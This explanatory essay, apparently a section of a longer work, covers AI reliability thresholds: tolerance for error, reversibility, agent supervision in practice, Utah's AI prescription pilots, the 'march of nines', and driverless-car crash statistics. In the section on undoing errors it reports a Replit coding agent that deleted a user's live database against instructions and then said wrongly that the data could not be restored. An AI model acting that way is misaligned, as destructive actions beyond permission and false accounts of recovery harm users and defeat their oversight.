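| Tolerance (q) compared with the average error | Blind user who accepts every answer | Calibrated user |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.34 |
| Twice as large | 0.50 | 0.55 |

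In the first row, the blind user loses as much per question as a perfect answer would gain, but the calibrated user still gains overall. When the blind user breaks even, the calibrated user gets about a third of the value of a perfect system. Once the system is good enough to use blindly, knowing its weak spots adds little. In strict jobs, better warnings about doubtful answers can therefore make a system useful sooner than better answers can.

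In this account, the pattern of weak spots persists as models improve. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones. The pattern persists because the account assumes that new knowledge is added at random. A developer who aimed new training data at the widest gaps would make the spans more even, and Gans treats that as a separate kind of investment.

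The calibrated user is also idealized, since no real system shows the exact expected error of each answer. Users mostly have to learn from experience where a system fails, and Gans finds that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways. Real users will therefore fall between the table's two columns.

### Undoing

A reversible error costs only as much as reversing it, provided that somebody notices in time. Suppose the bank holds each payment for a day and the company tells suppliers what to expect. If 95% of wrong payments are noticed before the money leaves, and cancelling one costs $5, the average wrong payment costs about $105 (0.95 × $5 + 0.05 × $2,000) instead of $2,000. The required accuracy falls from 99.8% to about 96.3%, slightly more than the system that is 95% accurate can achieve.

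Adding the $1 reviewer who catches 90% of errors turns a loss of about $96 per invoice into a gain of about $2.28, with no improvement in the system's own skill. This assumes that the errors she misses are no harder for suppliers to spot than the rest.

Reversing an action works only if someone has arranged for it in advance, as an accident in July 2025 showed. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. According to the agent's replies, the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate the databases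 that developers experiment on from the ones their customers use.

The same command on a practice copy would have wasted a few minutes. The mistake was serious because the agent had access to the live data and the only barrier was an instruction, which a language model may fail to follow. Masad's remedy made the same mistake less harmful without requiring a more accurate agent. The episode also shows that a way to undo an error is of little use to someone who doesn't know it exists, since Lemkin might have believed the agent and given up.

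An agent's request for approval of an irreversible action is useful only if it comes before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls asking afterwards "notification rather than control". This suggests that agents can act freely when people can reverse the result, but should wait for permission otherwise.

### Tolerating errors and checking for them

A task's error tolerance is different from how easy its results are to verify, but the two are easily confused because easy verification often makes errors tolerable. Gans's q combines them, and is large when stakes are low *or* verification is easy. The review formula treats the harm done by an uncaught error separately from ease of verification, which determines how much effort a check takes and how many errors it catches. Easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks both include some where an uncaught error does little harm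 and some where it does a lot.

| | Errors are tolerable | Errors are not tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Suggesting a slogan: a copywriter can judge it in seconds and ignore a bad one | Landing an aeroplane: anyone can see whether it worked, but only afterwards |
| **Hard to check** | Predicting which of two good slogans will sell more: a proper test would take months, but either will do | Deciding whether a patient should stay on the same drug: harm may take months to appear |

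Even easy checking makes errors tolerable only if it happens before the damage, or soon enough to reverse it. A program that fails its tests on a developer's laptop has harmed nobody, but the same failure while an aeroplane is landing would be a disaster, even if the instruments recorded it clearly.

Errors can be tolerable even if nobody ever finds them. A marketing department that always follows the system's prediction when choosing between two slogans may be wrong half the time without knowing it, and lose very little.

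The distinction matters for explaining why AI is more useful for some tasks than others. If developers can train models best on tasks that a computer can mark, as Wei argues, AI should be most *skilled* in the top row. If the consequences of errors decide where people use it, AI should be most *useful* in the left-hand column. Both accounts predict success with tasks that are easy to check and tolerant of errors, so success there isn't evidence for one over the other. The aeroplane and the second slogan are more informative because the accounts make different predictions about them.

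### How people limit agents in practice

Companies that use AI agents already rely on all three methods. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams with agents in real or pilot use. In the survey, 68% of such agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the outputs of 74%.

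At one company in the interviews, an agent investigates faults in live software but can only write reports for engineers, so it cannot break anything. Other teams let agents make changes in an isolated copy, where automatic checks run before the changes reach the real system. Some use a second model to score each answer, send the low-scoring ones to experts, and have people check a random sample of the rest. More than half of the agents served the company's own employees, and the teams said they often began there because mistakes mattered less and experts were available.

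Finance and banking was among the most common fields for these agents, at 44%, close behind technology at 48%. This suggests that strict fields can use imperfect AI, and it fits the idea that tolerance for errors comes from the workflow. However, the survey does not show what each bank's agents do, and some may only draft internal memos. Pan and colleagues recruited participants in 2025, partly through their own professional networks, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere or now. Teams also mentioned speed and the difficulty of predicting an agent's plans, as well as fear of errors, as reasons for limiting agents' steps.

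Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents built on its models took through other software. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% from agents with a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The last figure fits the threshold argument if people mostly give agents work they can undo. It is weak evidence on its own, because nobody knows what share of an office worker's actions are irreversible, and that share might also be under 1%. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions, and a programmer's work consists largely of small edits that are easy to reverse. Anthropic also relied on its model Claude to classify the actions, and could not see what its customers' staff did with the results.

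People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving every action beforehand to watching and stepping in. This is sensible when a bad edit is easy to reverse, but it would be dangerous to supervise payments the same way. Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, a form of abstention, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

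Other developers favour limits set in advance. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 50.5% of survey respondents set guardrails before an agent starts and 30.8% review its changes step by step. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely turned them from a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI", which in terms of the review formula means that checking had come to take too much effort.

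### Staged review in Utah

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing it as an agent proves reliable. Utah is trying a similar approach in medicine. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system is not allowed to start new prescriptions, alter treatment or handle controlled drugs, which ruled out some of the most harmful errors from the start.

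Doctors are initially responsible for catching the remaining errors. Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before Doctronic's system can handle that category alone, and that doctors then review a 10% sample. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

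TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought 31% of the handovers were overcautious. Out of every 100 requests, the system therefore recommended about six or seven renewals too readily and passed about nine requests to a doctor unnecessarily. The state's AI office called the overcaution welcome in a new system. Chow's rule supports that view, since an unnecessary handover takes a few minutes of a doctor's time and a bad renewal may do much more harm.

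The importance of a 9% disagreement rate in medicine depends on what the disagreements were about. About three months in, the state reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it analysed as carrying between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review.

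The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called in April for the state to suspend the programme. It warned that patients who renew a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The AI's error rate does not fully capture this risk, because the reviewing doctors judged each case on information the AI had gathered and would tend to miss whatever it had failed to ask about. Their agreement shows that the AI makes the decision a doctor would make from the same information, but not that an examination would have led to the same decision.

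A second Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, relies more on fixed rules for when to abstain. The Utah Department of Commerce says the system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person. Utah had four such pilots by October, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

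The plan is to relax review after 250 cases, but by Lijo's rule of thumb, 250 renewals without an error would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. That might be enough for a drug where a mistaken renewal does little harm, but it can't establish even two nines (99% reliability). Unlike full review, the later 10% sample would let nine in ten mistaken renewals reach the patient without a doctor having seen them, though it can reveal over time how often the system goes wrong.

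## The march of nines: why each further gain in reliability is slow

Checks, handovers and ways of undoing mistakes lower the accuracy a system needs, but jobs that tolerate few errors may still need several more nines than the system has. Andrej Karpathy made the best-known argument that nines come slowly when he spoke to Patel in October 2025, drawing on his five years leading self-driving at Tesla.

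### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy distrusts demonstrations, partly because an early one misled him. In about 2014 a Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought self-driving was very close. Eleven years later he told Patel that it was still nowhere near done. Self-driving had been demonstrated as early as 1986, when a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads.

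His explanation has four steps:

1. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine.
2. Every further nine takes the same amount of work.
3. Where failure is costly, a product needs many nines.
4. Therefore the gap between an impressive demonstration and a dependable product is long.

The conclusion also depends on how long each nine takes. If a nine took a week, a developer could add five in just over a month. Karpathy's only figure for the pace is his recollection that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, or 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. At that pace, five more nines would take 8 to 12.5 years.

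That wait is long because the threshold is so far away. This makes progress seem slow, but it is fast. An error rate that falls tenfold every 1.7 to 2.5 years halves every six to nine months. When each nine takes the same amount of work, steady effort makes errors fall exponentially, which few technologies manage for long.

Karpathy applied the argument only where failure has serious consequences. He exempted much "vibe coding", in which people let AI write software without looking closely at the code, but included production software, because a security flaw there could expose hundreds of millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel wondered whether coding needs to be as reliable as driving, where, by his figures, a person makes a mistake about once every seven years. He then noted that a coding agent works constantly, so it would do seven years' worth of work, and make its mistake,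 much sooner. Karpathy added that software engineering is in some ways the harder problem, because it is much broader than driving, which is one task among thousands.

### Where the phrase comes from

Elon Musk used the phrase before the interview, on a Tesla earnings call while Karpathy still worked at the company. He warned investors of a long march of nines and said each order of magnitude of reliability took a massive amount of work.

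Counting in nines is older still. *The March of Nines*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, describes makers of silicon wafers who have struggled for years to add nines to the purity of their crystals, and web hosting companies that boast of five nines of uptime. The essay is undated, but it responds to recent remarks by Karpathy, so it comments on the idea rather than originating it. To show why small percentages matter, Kelly compares two electricity supplies. One that works 99.9% of the time is off for about one working day a year, while one that works 99.99% of the time is off for about an hour.

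Kelly cites "workplace folklore" as the source of the claim that every nine takes equal work. He also reports that some technologists say each nine can take ten times as much time and money as the one before. Neither claim comes with data, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

### What the next nine costs

People often turn the claim that each nine takes the same amount of work into the much stronger claim that each nine takes as much work as all the earlier ones combined. The table compares these two claims with the tenfold version, taking the work for the first nine as 1.

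| Nine | Constant work | As much as all earlier nines together | Ten times the previous nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (90%) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second (99%) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Third (99.9%) | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Fourth (99.99%) | 1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Fifth (99.999%) | 1 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Total | 5 | 16 | 11,111 |

If each nine takes the same amount of work, only the second takes as much as everything before it. The fifth takes a quarter as much as the first four combined. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that every nine takes as much work as all the earlier ones combined, because people usually picture the step from 90% to 99% first, and there the two claims agree.

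In The Technium, Kelly argues that self-driving is several nines short of full autonomy, and that getting there may therefore take as much effort as all the progress so far. He puts Waymo's spending to date at about $25 billion and expects it to need another $25 billion and at least another decade. The forecast may be right, but the assumption that each nine takes the same amount of work supports it only if Waymo has as many nines left to gain as it has already gained.

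Another problem with measuring the next nine against all past work is that the number of nines so far depends on the unit. By Kelly's figures, human drivers have a collision that injures someone about once in a million miles, which is six nines per mile but only five per ten-mile trip. The gap between two reliable systems is almost the same in either unit, since a tenfold cut in crashes per mile is also a tenfold cut in crashes per trip. The claim that each nine takes the same amount of work as the last therefore hardly depends on the unit.

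### Rare situations

One explanation for why equal proportional cuts in the error rate take equal work is that developers fix common failures first and are left with rare ones. In an invented example, a self-driving car fails on 10% of its drives, and each cause of failure is a tenth as common as the one before.

| Cause of failure | Share of drives it spoils | Drives needed to meet it once, on average | Success rate after the fix |
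|---|---|---|---|
| Faded lane markings | 9% | 11 | 99% |
| A traffic light that has lost power | 0.9% | 111 | 99.9% |
| A police officer waving cars onto the wrong side of the road | 0.09% | 1,111 | 99.99% |

If every fix takes a team six months, each nine takes the same amount of engineering, as Karpathy says. His remark to Patel about the "different pockets of behavior that need patching" is consistent with this. But the driving needed to find each problem rises tenfold with each nine. If a company's fleet also grows tenfold between fixes, its engineers will hardly notice the increase and may report that every nine took the same effort. If the fleet stayed the same size, finding problems would soon take longer than fixing them.

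Musk has faced the same difficulty. According to Electrek (2026), he conceded on an April 2026 earnings call that unusual cases are hard and that unsupervised driving needs careful validation in each area before it reaches customers' cars.

The table is too simple because it has only one cause at each level of rarity. Real roads probably have many rare situations, each of which matters very little. Suppose instead that the tenth most common situation is a hundred times rarer than the most common, the hundredth is ten thousand times rarer, and so on, and that the car handles only the situations that appeared in its training data. For all but 1% of drives to be familiar, the car must learn roughly 60 situations. For all but 0.1%, it must learn roughly 600, and the rarest of these occurs a hundredth as often as the rarest of the 60. Each further nine therefore takes ten times as many fixes and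 a hundred times as much data, so both the engineering and the search grow.

In both examples, developers deal with situations one at a time. If a single improvement teaches a system to handle thousands of unfamiliar situations, gaining a nine could take much less work than in either example.

### When error falls as a power of the data

The hundredfold rise in data in the last example comes from a power law, a relationship in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If N is the amount of training data or computing power, the error rate is

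error rate = k × N^(−a),

where k is a constant and a measures how strongly errors respond to extra data or computing. Cutting the error rate to a tenth means multiplying N by 10^(1/a). In the example with many rare situations, a is 0.5, so each nine multiplies N by 10², or 100.

If N grows fourfold every year, the hundredfold increase needed for another nine takes about 3.3 years, since 4^3.3 ≈ 100. The table repeats this calculation for other values of a, which are illustrative and not measured from any particular system.

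| Exponent (a) | Increase in N for each nine | Years per nine if N grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 16.6 |

In every row, each nine takes the same amount of time but costs far more than the last, so someone who looked only at the dates would underestimate how much the effort grows. If a is 0.5 and one unit of data or computing always costs the same, a developer who spent $1 million to reach one nine would need $100 million for two, $10 billion for three and $1 trillion for four. Cheaper chips would slow this growth in cost, but they would have to become a hundred times cheaper every 3.3 years to cancel it.

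Past progress can be a poor guide to future progress. If regular nines depend on exponential growth in spending, they will slow sharply when spending can no longer grow, even if the technology hasn't changed. The usual misreading, that each new nine takes as much as everything so far, is also far too optimistic when measured in data or computing. With a at 0.5, a new nine needs 99 times as much as all the earlier ones together. The misreading would be exactly right only if doubling N cut errors tenfold, which needs an exponent of about 3.3.

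Even a smooth power law may be too optimistic an assumption. Kelly argues in The Technium that nobody reaches the next nine by doing more of the same. To go from 99.9% to 99.99%, he says, a web host needs new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and a reorganised company. If he is right, each nine requires new inventions, and there is no particular reason to expect these to arrive at equal intervals or take equal effort.

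Waymo takes a similar view of driving. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, quotes the company's claim that gradually improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". Waymo says a driverless car needs a system designed for that purpose from the start and hardened by driving with nobody behind the wheel. If so, a developer could add nines steadily for years and then find that the method could produce no more. But Waymo has a commercial interest in the claim, because it built its own cars this way and its rival Tesla is trying the gradual route.

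### Proving each nine

A third reason for slow progress is that somebody has to verify that a system is reliable enough, even if it already is. If a system has an error rate of q and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. That chance falls to 5% when q × n is about 3. This is why the rule of thumb for auditing invoices requires about 3/q outputs without an error to give 95% confidence that the error rate is below q.

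Each additional nine takes ten times as many trials to prove. A tester needs about 300 error-free trials to establish 99% reliability, 3,000 for 99.9% and 30,000 for 99.99%. These numbers follow from probability theory, so better AI does not change them.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

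The distance a company must drive to prove its cars are safe depends greatly on which failure it is trying to rule out. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a company could show that its cars match those rates by driving about 4 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. The distance also depends on the confidence required. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for individual components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million. At either confidence level, each further nine would multiply the distance by ten.

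The 275 million miles is also the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were about as deadly as human drivers and a company wanted to estimate their death rate to within 20%, it would have to wait for 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would take even longer to test, because they have fewer failures to count.

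Ten years later, the largest fleet has come close to the smaller number, 275 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported 270 million autonomous miles in September. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the 275 million assumes no deaths and a system that stays the same throughout, whereas a developer keeps changing its software. Strictly speaking, miles driven by an old version are evidence only about that version.

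Tesla's much smaller driverless fleet shows how little a clean record can prove. In July, the company told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covered every reported crash, that record would rule out only rates above about one crash per 127,000 miles. Human drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles, so cars that crashed four times as often as people could still have produced the same record.

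Someone who starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, and then sees n trials without an error, should expect about an even chance of at least one error in the next n. By this calculation, 380,000 clean miles would justify only even odds that the next 380,000 will also be clean. Greater confidence would require other evidence, such as knowledge of how the cars work.

Personal experience is even weaker evidence. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes five robotaxi rides in San Francisco with three companies, all basically flawless. It points out that nobody should now expect a mistake in 100 typical rides, so a perfect ride no longer distinguishes the best system from a much weaker one. Karpathy's perfect drive in 2014 was weak evidence for the same reason.

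Understanding Robots also describes a circular problem for newcomers. A regulator would like to know that a car is safe before allowing thousands onto the roads, but only thousands of cars on the roads can supply the data. Test tracks are too orderly, selected routes may be unusually easy, and a car with a human ready to intervene may perform differently without one. According to Lambert, Waymo says that even billions of simulated miles can't replace experience with nobody at the wheel. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

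The difficulty of proving reliability slows development as well as approval, because an engineer who changes a system has to find out whether the change helped. If the system fails once in 10,000 attempts, she needs about 100,000 attempts to see ten failures, and another 100,000 to see whether the new version fails less often. With one more nine of reliability, the same comparison takes a million attempts for each version. She can avoid this by repeatedly testing known hard cases, but those tests don't measure how the system handles hard cases nobody has found.

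### Patel's objections

Patel doubted that self-driving is a good guide to the rest of AI, and he offered three reasons.

The first was that self-driving engineers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already provide. If a man in the road is waving cars to one side, a modern model should have some idea of what he wants without special training. Deploying AI in a new field might then be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

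Karpathy replied that he was unsure how much ability language models gain without targeted work. He agreed that they generalise more broadly than a driving system, and that building a system for one purpose may even be harder in some ways, because the ability does not emerge as a by-product of a larger effort. But he does not believe that language models generalise automatically, because they still make many mistakes and have gaps that someone needs to fill.

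The disagreement is about two different benefits of a general model. The model may start at a higher success rate, so that a developer skips the first one or two nines but still has to do all the work for the rest. Or it may cope with situations that nobody prepared it for, so that the developer no longer has to find rare cases one by one and each later nine takes less work. Only the second benefit would speed up the march of nines. In his reply, Karpathy partly accepts the first and doubts the second, but neither he nor Patel offered a measurement.

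Waymo has since agreed with Karpathy, at least about cars. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of AI foundations, said the company published its lessons in August 2026 to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios also notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. Thirumalai's view is worth taking seriously because Waymo runs the largest driverless service mentioned here, but it leaves open Patel's question about other fields, where a model trained on text may know much more that is relevant than it does about traffic.

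Patel's second reason was speed. A car has to react at once, so it can carry only a small model, which he guessed would have tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An AI system that does office work can respond more slowly and so use a far larger model. Karpathy roughly agreed, though he expected some pressure for speed once such systems serve huge numbers of people.

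The third reason was that serving more passengers requires building more cars, whereas running another copy of a model costs little. Karpathy largely conceded this as well, telling Patel that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". But he expects digital systems to face their own versions of self-driving's obstacles, such as laws, insurance, hidden human helpers and people who put traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

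Cheap copies of a model speed up the march of nines more than Karpathy's answer suggests, because they make it easier to find faults and to prove that faults are rare. A thousand copies can make 30,000 attempts at a task in an afternoon, which would be enough to establish four nines. A fault that appears once in a million uses will turn up about once a day in a product with a million daily uses. If the fault is harmless, the developer can learn from it with almost no downside, whereas a car company can't collect crashes this way.

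The advantage is greatest where a computer can check the results. For invoices, someone has to check each payment against the contract and the delivery, however little the model costs to run, so 30,000 attempts require 30,000 audits. At a hypothetical $1 per audit, proving four nines would cost $30,000 and proving six nines would cost $3 million, which a large software company could afford. If a proper audit took an accountant an hour, proving six nines would take about 3 million hours of work.

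### Which premises rest on evidence

The best-supported premise is that systems need many nines of reliability when their failures do serious damage. It follows from arithmetic, since expected damage is the failure rate times the damage per failure, and aviation regulators have written it into their rules. The 90% figure for a demonstration is only a convenient round number, because demonstrations vary. A success rate means little until someone defines a failure and says whether the rate is per mile, per trip or per year.

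Nobody quoted here has measured how much work each nine takes. Karpathy was recalling his experience, and he wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three. Even if it gained exactly two in five years, each could have taken 2.5 years, or the second could have taken twice as long as the first (about 3.3 years and 1.7 years), and nobody could tell these apart from memory. Rabanser and colleagues also judge each nine to be about equally hard, but this is an informed opinion without a record of hours or dollars to support it.

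In driving, the gap between demonstration and product has been long. Tesla had only 59 robotaxis almost a year after it launched the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026). But costs and regulation can also slow a launch, and an ambitious forecast can make it look slow, so the delay does not show how much work each nine took.

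"Work" in this argument could mean engineers' hours, money, training data, computing power or years, and the examples above show that one of these can stay constant while another grows a hundredfold. Karpathy seems to mean engineering effort and time. The same claim about computing power is probably false if errors follow a power law.

### What would refute constant work

A direct test of whether each nine takes the same amount of work would need one task, one fixed definition of failure and a record of the total effort spent on each nine. If a developer took 1,000 engineer-hours to go from 90% to 99%, the constant-work hypothesis would predict about 1,000 more for 99.9% and another 1,000 for 99.99%. A record of 1,000, 3,000 and 9,000 hours would refute the hypothesis, as would 1,000, 300 and 90. Rising effort would strengthen the case that AI's usefulness will stay uneven and falling effort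 would weaken it, since the threshold argument depends on nines being slow to gain but doesn't require each to take the same effort.

The dates when successive nines arrive can't show on their own whether each nine takes the same amount of work, because spending changes too. If nines arrive faster and faster while the industry spends more and more, the work per nine may not have changed. If they arrive at a steady pace while spending multiplies, the work per nine is rising.

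An easy, general method for adding nines would be stronger evidence against the slow march than any single product's history. Taking a majority vote among several answers is one candidate, though it works well only if the answers seldom share the same mistake. Another would be two successive generations of models that each cut errors tenfold across many unrelated tasks, without anyone patching those tasks individually. A single such jump would fit Karpathy's view, because he accepts that general models bring some abilities without task-specific work. Repeated jumps beyond the second or third nine would be much harder for him to explain.

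Researchers would also need tests accurate enough to measure the improvement. If 1% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a perfect system will score about 99%, so researchers couldn't use that test to find out how much work it takes to go from 99% to 99.9% reliability.

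## Autonomous driving as the test case

Driverless taxis now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week in American cities, so driving, the usual example of a job that allows too few mistakes for AI, no longer fits that description. The taxis' crash records make it possible to compare their reliability with that of human drivers, and to ask why driverless cars took so long to develop.

### From demonstrations to a service

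Carnegie Mellon University's truck drove itself in 1986, Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and Karpathy had his faultless ride in 2014. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

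Waymo has grown fast since then, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). In 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and it now operates in 15 markets (UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, up from one million in early 2023.

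### Waymo's crashes and people's crashes

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Someone suffers a serious injury or dies | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

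The human crash rates come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Data on Waymo's own crashes come from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

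Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. By the statistical method Waymo uses, a count of three gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For injuries of any kind, the count is about 183 and the interval for the reduction is narrower, at 79% to 85%. These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for mistakes in the human benchmark. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

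Waymo benefits when these numbers look good, but its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal and anyone can download the data. The IIHS study is a useful check. IIHS researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

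The two analyses agree on injuries but differ on San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes and Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS also counted minor collisions, and Waymo's weighting of streets in the human benchmark matters most in a city where some streets are much more dangerous than others. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than among human drivers, but the sample was small. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers overall, but how much less depends on which crashes are counted and which streets are used for the benchmark.

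DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that robotaxis should be compared with taxi drivers rather than the average driver, and cites a New York study in which taxi and livery drivers crashed a third less often than other drivers. If that held everywhere and for injury crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.5 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower. Sober, attentive drivers would set a higher standard, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

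Another objection is that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so nobody inside the car can be hurt. This probably explains some of the fall in injuries. However, airbags in Waymo's cars open whether or not anyone is inside, and they open 95% less often than in the human benchmark.

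### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

Tesla's driverless record is shorter but growing quickly. Its robotaxis had covered 3.1 million miles without an employee on board by 18 October 2026, about eight times the total Compton reported in July. Tesla says they injured nobody, whereas human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance (Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026)).

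If 9.1 is a fair estimate, the chance of getting zero by luck is about one in 9,000. But Tesla counts an injury only if its car made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

The robotaxis also drive mostly at low speeds in limited areas. In the 43 crash reports on file with NHTSA, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph (UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026)). A low injury rate on such streets is good, but we can infer little from it about safety on a 60 mph road.

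Tesla's earlier record was worse. By mid-January its robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles (Fortune, 2026). EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts the human average at about one crash per 200,000 miles, including unreported minor ones, so Tesla's rate was roughly 3.5 times as high. In December the company claimed 10 million autonomous miles but did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving (Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

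Crash rates can't be compared for other companies because they must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteered it. IIHS found 10 police-reportable crashes for Amazon's Zoox and 50 for Cruise, whose robotaxi business General Motors closed in December 2024. Without mileage, it is impossible to tell whether either count is high or low for the distance driven.

### How many nines a driver has

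The injury rates above can be converted into nines, but the number of nines depends on whether one attempt is a trip, a year of driving or a single decision. An average trip is about 8 miles, which is Waymo's 4 million miles a week divided by its 500,000 rides and includes the empty driving between passengers. For illustration, the table assumes that a year of driving covers 12,000 miles, and that a car averages 20 mph and adjusts its course ten times a second, which makes 1,800 decisions per mile.

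| One attempt is | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | 8.7 nines | 9.4 nines |
| A mile | 5.4 nines | 6.2 nines |
| A trip | 4.5 nines | 5.3 nines |
| A year of driving | 1.3 nines | 2.1 nines |

Human drivers on these city streets are about 95.5% reliable over a year, which sounds no better than the slogan writer, but they are extremely reliable per decision. Waymo leads them by about three quarters of a nine in every row of the table, and by about 1.3 nines for serious injuries.

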